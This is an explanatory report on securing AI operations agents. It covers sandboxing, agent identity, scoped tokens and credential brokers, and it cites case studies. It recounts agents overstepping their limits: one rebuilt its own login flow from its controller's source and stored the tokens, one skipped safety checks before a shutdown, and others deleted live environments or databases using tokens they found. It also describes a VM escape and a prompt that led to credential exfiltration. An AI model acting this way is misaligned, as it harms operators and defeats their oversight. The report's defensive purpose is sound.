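When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. But the program read the project's settings at startup, before it asked, and those settings could include a command to run automatically. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project just to review it could therefore run the stranger's command without agreeing to anything. In the other cases, the program similarly processed input from the folder before the user had decided whether to trust it.

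Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or runs a project's own settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat local settings files, and programs that listen for connections from the same machine, as suspiciously as they would a request from the internet.

An agent that starts by itself at night has nobody to answer a trust prompt. The shop would have to decide in advance, by having its agent load settings only from a place that neither the agent nor outsiders can change.

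### Separating reasoning from execution

Cowork's first version ran the agent loop inside the virtual machine, along with the code that Claude wrote, so no outside program could exempt a command from that isolation. This was a security advantage over Claude Code, where a program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. An injected prompt or a tired user can lead that program to run something unprotected.

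But the arrangement was unreliable. If the virtual machine failed to start, so did the loop, and Cowork became unusable. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. Now, when the virtual machine fails, commands return an error, but Claude can still use its file and web tools and help the user find the fault.

The virtual machine still controls which files and network connections are available to any code Claude runs, so Anthropic judges that the move had minimal security impact. But Anthropic explains that in local sessions, Claude's file reads and writes, web fetches and any local connectors also now run outside the virtual machine, directly on the user's device, where the application's own permission system checks them. A mistake in those checks matters more now that the virtual machine no longer contains these actions.

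Microsoft made a similar split for security. Its Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent does much the same work as the shop's agent, investigating and repairing faults in live cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft explains that the loop, the tools, the credentials and the code written by the model originally shared one machine.

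During an early test, the agent's temporary login to GitHub, a site that hosts code, expired. The agent read the source code of the program that controlled it, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens for later use. Microsoft concluded that better checks on the same machine wouldn't have solved the problem, because an agent can inspect, change or stop a check that runs beside it. The current design has four parts:

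| Component | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The main runtime, which Microsoft trusts | Processes messages, chooses tools and writes replies |
| Execution | A microVM belonging to that agent | Runs commands, file operations, analysis code and connector tools |
| Identity service | A separate service | Manages the credentials |
| Network proxy | A separate service | Checks and routes every outgoing request |

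Suppose the agent needs to search the logs of a failing service. The model requests the search, and the runtime sends the microVM a structured message with the tool's name and inputs. The microVM starts a new process for this one call, which can't see the settings of any other call. The identity service arranges access to the log store, and the proxy checks the request on its way out. The results go back to the runtime, and the system shuts down the process and anything it started. According to Microsoft, the reasoning side and the sandbox exchange only structured messages, and the reasoning side never directly touches the sandbox's files or processes.

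Microsoft chose microVMs over containers because it wanted each agent to have its own kernel. The underlying service keeps sandboxes ready in advance and, according to Microsoft, supplies one in less than a second, so slow starts no longer count against microVMs as they once would have.

Microsoft's article and its product documentation seem to differ on whether the agent can install software packages. In the article, it can do so inside its microVM. According to the documentation, the environment comes with more than 700 Python packages and doesn't support adding arbitrary ones. The second arrangement would be safer, because OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service for installing packages.

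The split makes it much harder for the agent to tamper with its own controls, but it doesn't protect the model from instructions planted in the results that come back.

A sandbox also restricts only the actions that go through it, as Pirch and colleagues point out. IronClaw, one of the four agents they studied, confines the tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server. Microsoft found that an action it had blocked in one tool of its own system was still possible through another way of running commands. It has since closed this gap.

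Separation can also make an agent faster. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that at first kept the loop, the session's records and the model's code in a single container. When the container failed, Anthropic lost the session, and every new session had to wait for a container even if it never ran code. After the split, the service starts a container only when the model requests one. The median wait for the first piece of output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%. If a container crashes, the model now receives a failed tool call and can request a new container.

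### Do standard components hold?

Anthropic's general lesson from its three products is to be wary of custom components. Hypervisors, system-call filters and container software have survived years of attacks. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that these standard parts had held in every deployment it described, while its own additions had failed. Those additions included the start-up code in Claude Code and a custom proxy that let data out through an approved address.

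Cowork's desktop app had a similar flaw. It started its virtual machine from a stored disk image without checking that the image was intact, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-7574*, a vulnerability database entry. Someone who could already run code on the user's Mac could alter the image, and the app would then use the altered version every time it started the virtual machine. The flaw was in Anthropic's app, not in the hypervisor.

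A case from July 2026 fits less well. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that security researchers at Accomplish AI showed Cowork's agent could get out of its virtual machine and read files across the host Mac, including cloud credentials. The escape combined two faults. The Linux kernel inside the virtual machine, a standard component, had a flaw that let ordinary code gain administrator rights there. The virtual machine also had a writable link to far more of the host's file system than the user's chosen folder, and it kept the agent out by requiring administrator rights to use that link.

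So a standard part did fail, but a choice in Anthropic's design allowed that failure to lead to an escape. Anthropic had planned for an agent gaining full control inside the virtual machine, and had put two of its six isolation mechanisms outside the inner kernel so that they would keep working if this happened. The broad link still let the agent reach the host's files.

Accomplish AI estimated that the problem had exposed about 500,000 Mac users. Anthropic closed the report without issuing a direct fix, then released a version of Cowork that runs in the cloud by default. The Next Web reports that people who still run Cowork locally remain exposed unless they tighten the configuration themselves, for instance by sharing less of the file system.

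Dinaburg's test is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's claim, because the standard virtualisation software it used had flaws, some of them previously unreported. The argument for standard parts is that they have withstood human attackers for a long time. That record is weaker evidence of security once a model can search the same code for hours and combine several small flaws into an escape.

The advice is still good, because a proxy that one company wrote last year has flaws too, and fewer people have looked for them. But a buyer shouldn't accept the name of a well-known hypervisor as proof of isolation, and should ask what the vendor has connected to it.

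### What the shop's sandbox can't prevent

The shop could avoid much of this by not letting its agent run code, since three narrow tools would cover its three jobs. If the engineers also want it to write scripts that analyse the logs, the temporary container on a server is the best starting point. A developer's laptop holds other credentials and might be closed at three in the morning. The agent loop should run separately from these scripts, as in Azure SRE Agent, and the three tokens should stay out of the container.

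*Containing the Autonomous Operator* sets out a similar design for operations agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The design can use either gVisor or Kata Containers, which puts each group of containers in a small virtual machine. Each session gets a new sandbox, because anything left behind in a reused one can affect the next user's session. For the shop, it is worth the extra cost to run these sandboxes on separate machines from the ones that run checkout, because an escape on a shared machine could put the agent's code right beside a live service.

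Even perfect isolation doesn't stop an agent from restarting checkout, because the restart request leaves the sandbox by a permitted route. Microsoft has seen an agent misuse legitimate access in this way, without stealing a credential or escaping from a sandbox. The agent had to complete five safety checks before shutting down any virtual machine. Once, the logging service failed after the agent had done only three. It should have stopped, but it relied on a similar case in its memory, in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead.

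For this reason, Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* calls the permissions a customer grants, rather than any sandbox, "the primary security boundary" on what the agent can do. The Kubernetes design likewise adds rules at the live system, which rejects an agent's request to delete a running service or reduce it to zero copies. To delete a service, the agent has to propose a change to the system's stored configuration. At the shop, rules like these would keep the agent from deleting checkout, but they would still allow a harmful rollback because rolling back releases is one of the agent's jobs.

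## Whose authority the agent uses and how far it extends

A live system can refuse an agent's request to delete checkout only if it can identify the agent and look up what the agent is allowed to do. Identifying who is making a request is called authentication, and the separate check of whether that party may take the requested action is called authorisation.

Administrators usually grant permissions through roles, which are named sets of permissions, such as "service operator", that a person or a program can hold. A token can also carry scopes, which limit that token to some of the role's permissions and can't add new ones. If a role allows twenty actions and a token is scoped to two of them, whoever holds the token can use it for only those two.

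### One restart, step by step

Suppose the shop has given its operations agent its own account, called night-operations, with a role that covers the agent's three jobs. Each of the three tokens is scoped to one job. At 3:04, the model requests a restart of checkout. The program around the model sends the request to the shop's cloud platform and attaches the restart token.

The platform first authenticates the request. It confirms that the shop's token service issued the token, that nobody has altered or revoked it, and that it hasn't expired. The token belongs to night-operations, so the platform treats the request as coming from night-operations.

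The platform then looks for a permission that covers this action on this service. The role allows a restart of checkout and so does the token's scope, so the platform restarts checkout and adds a line to its audit log with the account, the action, the service and the time. Without a matching permission it would have refused, since a sound system blocks anything that nobody has expressly allowed. Small changes to the request change the outcome:

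| Request | Authentication | Authorisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart checkout with the restart token | Passes | Role and scope both allow it | Checkout restarts |
| Restart checkout with an expired token | Fails | Not reached | Refused |
| Delete checkout with the restart token | Passes | Neither role nor scope allows it | Refused |
| Read the logs with the restart token | Passes | The role allows it, but the token's scope doesn't | Refused |
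| Restart checkout from a thief's computer with a copy of the token | Passes | Role and scope both allow it | Checkout restarts |

A thief can use a stolen token because authentication proves only that the sender has a valid one. Some platforms tie a token to one machine or network so that a copy fails elsewhere, and a company can also keep the token out of the agent's reach. Neither defence helps if a stranger's text in the logs leads the model to request a restart, because that request comes from the approved machine with a valid token.

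### The agent's own identity or the user's permissions

Google's Amanda Walker describes agents as an insider risk that operates at machine speed, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). Like a dishonest or careless employee, an agent already has valid access. The company has to decide whose access the agent uses. The shop gave its agent a separate account, as it would for a new employee, but it could have let the agent act with the permissions of whoever is using it.

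A separate account suits an agent that works at night, when no engineer is logged in whose permissions it could borrow. It also keeps the audit log clear. If the agent used an engineer's login, the log would record the agent's actions under the engineer's name, and an investigator might not be able to tell which of them deleted a server. The shop can also revoke the agent's tokens without locking an engineer out during an emergency, and it can give the account fewer permissions than any engineer has.

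The trouble starts when many people share the agent. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company agent that helps developers and runs on a company-wide credential. If a developer asks for code they have no access to, the agent will fetch it. The same could happen at the shop if warehouse staff could message the operations agent. If a worker asked for a customer's address, the log store would return it because night-operations has permission to read the logs, even though the worker does not. The agent would then be a confused deputy, although nobody had broken into anything.

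Delegation fixes this. The company issues an on-behalf-of token, which lets the agent use only a particular user's permissions. The log store then refuses the agent's request just as it would refuse the warehouse worker's. Goel notes that these tokens also preserve the audit trail, which works best if each token names both the user and the agent. The drawbacks are that the company has to run a system for issuing and managing tokens, tight scopes can interfere with the work, and the agent is less autonomous than one with a long-lived account.

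In a cruder form of delegation, the agent runs with the user's full login, or with whatever credentials happen to be on the machine. Goel calls this ambient authority, because the agent gets it from its surroundings without anyone granting it for the task. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent based on GPT-5.1 five tools, including a command line, and ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences. In one scenario the agent needed only to read and write files, but it used the command line or otherwise overstepped in 40% of the runs. In another, where the machine's settings contained secrets, it overstepped in all ten runs. Goel built the scenarios to illustrate these failures, so the percentages don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work, but they suggest that an agent may use access merely because it is available.

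Even with a carefully delegated token, the agent can become a confused deputy. The token stops users from getting more access than they should have, but it doesn't stop a stranger from exploiting a user's access. If a shopper has planted instructions in the logs and a senior engineer asks the agent to search the logs, the agent reads those instructions while it holds the engineer's permissions. Delegation therefore limits the agent least when its user has many permissions, which is when a separate account limits it most.

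Anthropic asks whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suggests that a blend may be best. In the design it describes for Cowork, the virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for one session, and revoking that token leaves the user's own access intact.

One way to blend the user's authority with the agent's is to allow only what both are permitted to do. Suppose the night-operations agent may read logs, restart services and roll back releases. A senior engineer may do all of that and also delete servers, but the agent still can't delete a server on the engineer's behalf. A trainee may only read logs, so the agent can only read logs when acting for the trainee. When the agent works alone at night, only its own account's permissions limit it.

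| | Separate account | User's full login | Only what both may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most the agent can do | Whatever the company granted the account | Everything the user can do | The overlap between the two |
| Name in the audit log | The agent's, often without the user's | The user's | Both, if the token names both |
| What revocation cuts off | The agent, for everyone who uses it | The user along with the agent | As little as one session |
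| Main weakness | Users can get more access than they hold | A mistake or a planted instruction has the user's full reach | There are two sets of permissions to keep correct |

The blend works well inside one company. It is harder to use when an agent crosses from one company's systems to another's, because the second company has to recognise both the agent and the user. Anthropic says it is only starting to deal with this problem, and NIST, the American standards agency, has a project on it.

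Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list least privilege and traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They also point out that responsibility is spread across several parties. At the shop, the cloud platform sets which roles and scopes exist, the agent's vendor determines whether the agent can use them, and the shop chooses the settings. If the vendor's product accepts only an administrator's key, the shop can't use the platform's narrower roles to limit the agent.

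### Narrowing the permissions

The simplest way to narrow a permission is to limit it to specific resources. If a token's restart permission covers only checkout, the agent can't use it to restart the payment service. Platforms don't always offer permissions this fine, and Goel blames some of the excess permissions on tools that bundle too much. If the smallest role on the shop's platform covers every service in a project, the shop could move checkout into its own project.

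The company can also give an agent read access without write access. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can write to a live system. The shop's log token is read-only, so the agent can't break anything with it directly. But Goel describes how a failing tool can write an error message that contains keys. An agent that finds such a key in the logs may be able to use it to write to a live system.

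Short expiry times make stolen tokens less useful. If the restart token expires after fifteen minutes, a copy that someone finds the next day won't work. The agent then needs a fresh token for each job, so the shop has to protect whatever issues them. Expiry also doesn't prevent harm within those fifteen minutes, which is long enough for software to send thousands of requests.

Finally, a permission can depend on the task. The platform might allow a restart of checkout only while an alert about checkout is open, and no more than three times per alert. This would prevent a pointless restart when no alert is open, but the agent could still do harm by restarting checkout during an alert at noon on the busiest day of the year.

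These limits can fail if the agent can trigger a system with wider permissions. Goel gives the example of an agent in a well-isolated container that can start a company's automated build and release jobs. The jobs run with live credentials and permission to deploy, so the agent can indirectly reach far more than its container allows. The shop's release token likewise only lets the agent start a rollback job, but the release system that runs the job can change every service in the shop. The shop therefore has to restrict the job as well, for instance by letting it roll back only checkout, and only to the previous release.

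### Permissions that change with the task

These limits are easier to set when the company knows in advance what the agent will need. In a Google-led paper, Christodorescu and colleagues argue that if an agent takes whatever request a user types, the system should predict which permissions each request needs and allow only those. In their example, an agent asked to comment on a software issue would have no access to anything else in the user's browser session.

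The prediction is difficult because requests leave out so much. An agent asked to summarise one issue may discover that the issue depends on another, and a good summary would cover both. Covering both is useful, but it resembles prompt injection because text on a web page has changed what the agent is doing. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the two by where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task. They add that current agents cannot reliably tell where an instruction came from.

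The shop would have the same problem. Suppose checkout fails at night because of a fault in the payment service, which it depends on. The alert is for checkout, so the system lets the agent read checkout's logs, restart it and roll it back. The agent can't see the payment logs, and the shop loses orders until an engineer wakes up. The shop could avoid this by granting access to both services every night, but then a planted instruction could reach both on any night.

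When a second request arrives, the system could clear the agent's context and predict the permissions afresh, which is secure but discards everything the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, any text from strangers in it could influence the new prediction. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an open problem. They hope for policy languages precise enough that software can work out how each added permission changes the agent's total privileges.

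The system also needs a suitable place to enforce the limits on the agent's authority. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, but a rule about clicks is nearly meaningless because the same click can read a page or submit a form. The research system ceLLMate therefore applies its rules to the web requests that the clicks produce. Two other research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, have the agent write its plan as a program so that ordinary security tools can analyse it before it runs.

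Unlike fixed permissions, permissions predicted by a language model may set the wrong limit, even though the environment enforces that limit strictly. It would help to show the model only the user's request, never web pages or logs, and to have it choose from a maximum set of permissions that a person has fixed in advance. The shop may not need a model for this, since its alerts name the failing service and an engineer could write a short list of which permissions go with which alert. An agent that takes any request from any employee can't rely on such a list, and the research problems remain an obstacle for it.

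### Kiro and the engineer's access

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The service was disrupted for 13 hours. Gizmodo adds that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than usual.

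In its statement, Amazon blames the disruption on user error, "not AI". It says a role was misconfigured and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The statement doesn't mention a deletion. Amazon also said in the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action.

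The press account implies that an approval gate was missing, because an agent could delete a live environment without a second person agreeing. Amazon's account implies that least privilege was not enforced, because a correctly configured role would have blocked the deletion whoever requested it. But Amazon's fixes included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so it evidently thought a second person was missing too, and the two sides disagree more about blame than about the fix.

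Docker argues that Kiro also lacked an identity of its own, so the cloud platform received a valid request from an engineer and had no way to apply stricter rules to the agent. Docker sells sandboxes for agents and gives no source for its detailed reconstruction of the incident. Its argument about identity is still good, because on both accounts the engineer's excess permissions were what mattered. If AWS had allowed only what the engineer and Kiro were both permitted to do, the mistake in the engineer's role would not have let Kiro delete a live environment unless someone had also given Kiro permission to do so.

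Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, though Gizmodo replied that no person had. The role determined how much damage was possible. The agent probably made that damage more likely, since few engineers would delete a whole live environment to repair it.

Whether the incident was part of a pattern is still in dispute. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported at least two AWS outages involving AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim of a second one entirely false. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents for a later Amazon meeting originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

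### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance published its first findings five days later, and The Jerusalem Post carried Reuters' summary of them as *Binance: Hackers used fake job interview to compromise computers in attack*. The attackers had compromised one engineer's computer in June through a tampered developer tool, and another's in September through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.

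Nine days later, the attackers used one developer's computer and credentials stolen from the other to run a malicious script. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the script targeted the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. The attackers took more than 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, so even a credential that expired after fifteen minutes would have lasted long enough.

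The AI tool has a confirmed role in only one step, the move from one engineer's computer to two colleagues' systems. Nothing published shows that the tool could sign transfers, and the final step relied on a human developer's credentials. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) points out that Binance's report doesn't establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI. He lists "an over-broad deployment permission" among the ordinary weaknesses the attackers exploited, so excessive authority outside the AI tool may have mattered more than any the tool had.

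*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and decommissioned the affected engineers' credentials. Binance had also replaced the first engineer's computer and reset the credentials after the June infection. But by then the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets and what each person did, and revoking credentials can't remove that knowledge.

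The public still doesn't know what the AI tool was, which credentials it held, whose account it used or whether anyone had to approve its actions. Binance's findings are preliminary and subject to independent review. If the tool ran with the compromised engineer's permissions, it gave the attackers no authority that the engineer lacked, and the engineer's access was probably too wide. If it had a broader account of its own, it may have acted as a confused deputy for the attackers. Or it may have had no special access and only helped them find information or write code. Each possibility calls for a different fix, and an audit log that names both the tool and the person using it would help investigators determine which one happened.

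## Keeping passwords and keys out of the agent's reach

The shop could give its agent the three tokens and tell it never to reveal them, but their safety would then depend on the model's judgement. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgement by giving agents account details for fictional services and exposing the agents to phishing, which uses fake messages and websites to collect such details. All seven models sent some of the details to fake sites, even when they had been asked only to sort an inbox.

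Keeping secrets out of an agent's reach is safer than relying on instructions to protect them. When a user had asked for a login, giving models a list of genuine addresses and telling them to check it reduced both leaks and needless refusals for most models. But when models received a fake link related to a real task, even the best one found the genuine site and logged in without leaking anything only 27.7% of the time.

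### Where credentials end up

Credentials often sit in files that the agent can open. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, reports tokens in code repositories, configuration files and command history. *Caging the Agents* describes an audit of a healthcare company's agents that found credentials in start-up scripts and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read.

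The team also found tokens in environment variables, the named values a program receives when it starts. Security advice has long favoured these over files because they keep secrets off the disk. NVIDIA considers that reasonable when a company runs only its own code, but an agent that can run commands can also read the variables. Blocking network access didn't keep the secrets safe, because the testers could often get agents to reveal them in the chat.

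Users also paste keys into the prompt. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how such a key can spread into the conversation history, logs, error messages, the agent's long-term memory and code the model writes. Deleting the original message leaves the other copies in place, so the safe response is to revoke the key and issue a new one.

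Credentials can also reach an agent through tool output, which is a less obvious route. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. They found that 520 leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 by design. Among the careless ones, 73.5% of the problems came from code that printed sensitive values, usually left over from testing. Printing them does little harm on a developer's own screen, but agent software captures printed text and adds it to the prompt. Some developers had also written keys directly into their code, and after they removed them, the keys remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects.

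An agent can also come across a secret in the data it has to read. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent once found a customer's credential in a code repository during an investigation. It repeated the credential in its report and stored it in its long-term memory, along with a reminder to leave it alone. Even with the reminder, the secret was now in two more places that nobody would think to check when replacing it.

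### Two separate aims

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar separates two aims: keeping a secret from the model's provider, which receives everything in the prompt, and keeping it out of the agent's own environment, where code the model has written can search for it.

A company can keep secrets from the provider without keeping them out of the sandbox, or the reverse. Suppose the shop puts its restart token in an environment variable, and a script uses the token without printing it. The provider never receives the token, but any other code in the sandbox can read it. If the shop instead keeps all three tokens outside the sandbox, the agent may still read a password that a developer once logged by mistake and send it to the provider.

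Tool output still needs to be screened for secrets even when credentials are kept outside the sandbox. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognised secrets from this output before the model receives it, but such a filter can miss a password that looks like an ordinary word.

### How a credential broker handles one restart

A credential broker achieves the second aim and, for the credentials it holds, the first as well. At the shop, a restart would go like this:

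1. The model requests a restart of checkout. The software around it sends the broker the name of the action, the name of the service and a session token. The session token identifies this run of the agent and works only with the broker.
2. The broker checks that the session is still open and that this agent may restart checkout.
3. The broker fetches the real restart token from a vault, an encrypted store for secrets. It writes the request to the cloud platform itself and adds the token. All of this happens outside the sandbox.
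4. The platform checks the token and restarts checkout.
5. The broker records what happened and returns only the result, with no token in it.

In a looser design, the agent writes the whole web request and a proxy adds the credential on the way out. McKerchar warns that a hijacked agent could point the proxy at an attacker's address and collect the credential there. The proxy can prevent this by adding each credential only to requests for one fixed address. But the agent can still use every function at that address that the credential permits.

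The stricter design above lets the agent choose only from a list of actions and fill in a few values. Someone has to define each action in advance. That would be a serious drawback for a general assistant, but the shop needs only three actions. McKerchar suggests starting with a company's three to five most sensitive connections, and found no single project that supplies the whole design.

Kenney and colleagues tested a proxy of the looser kind, made by their own company, Corvic, with each credential tied to one address. Code in the sandbox could use a GitHub account without holding its token, and when it contacted three outside websites that repeat back whatever they receive, they sent back no sign of a credential. All 16 security checks passed, but this was a small test by a vendor, and it left out redirects, where a website forwards a request to another address. The proxy also put one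 key in the wrong part of a request, which leaked nothing but kept the agent from using that service.

### Published designs compared

| Design | Where the real credential stays | What the agent's environment holds |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent | A separate identity service | A single-use stand-in, according to Microsoft's engineers |
| Anthropic's Claude Cowork, local version | The keychain of the user's computer | A session token with reduced permissions |
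| Anthropic's Managed Agents | A vault outside the sandbox | A placeholder, for keys that programs expect in an environment variable |
| Agyn | The container of the tool that needs it | No tool credentials, only a network identity for that agent |

Microsoft's version works with ordinary command-line tools. The tools request a credential in the usual way and receive a stand-in that is valid for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. A proxy outside the microVM checks the stand-in and replaces it with a short-lived credential in the outgoing request.

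Microsoft's product documentation is less clear about whether the tool's code handles the token. In one passage, Microsoft says the identity service, called a sidecar because it runs alongside the agent, issues a short-lived token to the tool's process inside the sandbox. Later on the same page, it says the proxy attaches the token and the tool's code never handles it. Microsoft's *Security Overview* supports the second account. If the first were right, malicious code in that process might be able to copy a working token, and some tokens last about an hour. Microsoft's claim that credential theft is "structurally impossible" would then be too strong.

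In Cowork's local version, Anthropic leaves the user's credentials in the keychain, the operating system's password store. Code inside the virtual machine can still use the session token there, within the token's reduced permissions. The keychain arrangement also depends on the virtual machine containing the agent. In the July escape, the agent reached cloud credentials stored elsewhere on the Mac.

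Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, originally kept tokens in the same container as the code Claude wrote, so an attacker could steal them just by persuading Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic considered narrower tokens but didn't want to rely on guessing what an increasingly capable model can't do with limited access. It moved the tokens for outside tools into a vault. A proxy now accepts a token tied to the session, fetches the matching credential and calls the outside service. For programs that expect a key in an environment variable, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a placeholder that the system swaps for the real key as the request leaves.

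For code repositories, Anthropic instead uses the repository's token to copy the code when the sandbox starts, then builds the token into the sandbox's connection to that repository. Anthropic says the agent can send and receive code without handling the token, but doesn't explain what stops other code in the sandbox from reading the token. Customers have reason to ask, since repositories were among the places where NVIDIA's testers found tokens.

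*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) presents an open-source platform that keeps credentials closer to the agent. Each tool server runs in its own container beside the agent's, and the platform gives each secret only to the container that needs it. The containers can exchange messages but can't see each other's files or running programs. The platform also gives each agent a digital certificate at startup to identify it to other services, and deletes this identity when the agent stops. The strength of the isolation depends on how the operator configures the machines. With ordinary containers, a flaw in the shared kernel could expose one container's secrets to another. Benkovich and Valkov compare the platform's features with those of its competitors but don't report testing it against attacks.

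The agent's software also needs a key to call the model. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a setup in which a proxy holds this key and a separate gateway holds the credentials for other tools. In the healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents*, one sidecar holds both kinds and limits how often the agent can send requests, where they can go and how large they can be.

All of these designs gather valuable credentials in one place, which makes that place worth attacking. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 incident in which Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for hosted applications, and advised them to replace their credentials. Agents can also find flaws in a trusted service they are allowed to call, as happened with OpenAI's package service. A broker should therefore accept few kinds of request and run on a machine that the agent's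 code can reach only through those requests.

### The theft that looked like a normal request

Credential brokers are harder to introduce on an employee's computer, where people keep credentials for their own work. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, a deceived employee ran a harmful prompt in Claude Code, which could read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent them out in 24 of 25 repeats, but every repeat used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often this kind of attack succeeds in general.

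Anthropic's model-level defences check whether an action fits what the user wants. If a web page contains a planted instruction to send away a password, the action conflicts with the user's request, and a classifier might detect that. In the exercise, the instruction came from the user, so there was no conflict to detect. The individual steps weren't unusual either, since developers' tools routinely read credentials and contact outside services. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

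Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the file out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing data. With a broker, the file wouldn't need to be in the environment.

The prompt itself then became a hazard. Staff shared it in Slack, the company's chat service, to discuss what had happened, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

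### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the hosting company, gave its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

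The Cursor agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a routine task in staging, a copy of a system where developers try out changes. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It then looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete data. Abdelwahab confirms that it was a long-lived token stored on the user's machine, with access to everything in the account. They disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen one with less access. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, but concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the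 choice obvious.

Abdelwahab is probably right about which tokens existed. But none of those three tokens is limited to changing domains, so Crane's complaint about operations still seems valid. If the domains belonged to live services, a token for the live environment might still have allowed the deletion.

The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared along with the volume, and the company restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

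Railway had separate disaster backups, and Abdelwahab reports that it recovered all the data. Crane confirmed the recovery in a 27 April post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Both Crane and Railway's chief executive say the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in contact, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions of this kind.

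When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. But Crane says that both Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules told the agent not to take destructive actions, and these didn't stop it.

A broker that offered only domain changes would have prevented the deletion, as long as no other copy of the token remained on the machine. The agent would have had no token to find and no delete action to request. But a proxy that added the token to any request to Railway would have let the deletion through, even if the agent never saw the token.

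### A safe key can still do harm

The shop faces the same limit. A stranger could plant instructions in text that ends up in its logs, and the agent might follow them.

| What the agent tries to do | If the tokens are in its sandbox | If a broker holds the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Send the restart token to the stranger | The stranger can restart checkout from anywhere until the token expires or the shop revokes it | The agent has only a session token, which is useless to anyone who can't reach the broker |
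| Roll back a healthy release of checkout | The rollback goes through | The rollback goes through, because it is one of the agent's permitted actions |

The broker prevents the theft but still helps carry out the harmful rollback. The agent could also cause that rollback without an attacker, by misreading the logs. Microsoft's agent used valid access when it shut down a virtual machine after only three of its five safety checks. In a milder example from GitHub, an agent with no secrets floods a project with pointless requests until its maintainers can't keep up.

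Kenney and colleagues rated the risks out of 25 before and after adding a broker. The risk from a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, but the difference makes sense because a broker changes who holds the key without changing its permissions.

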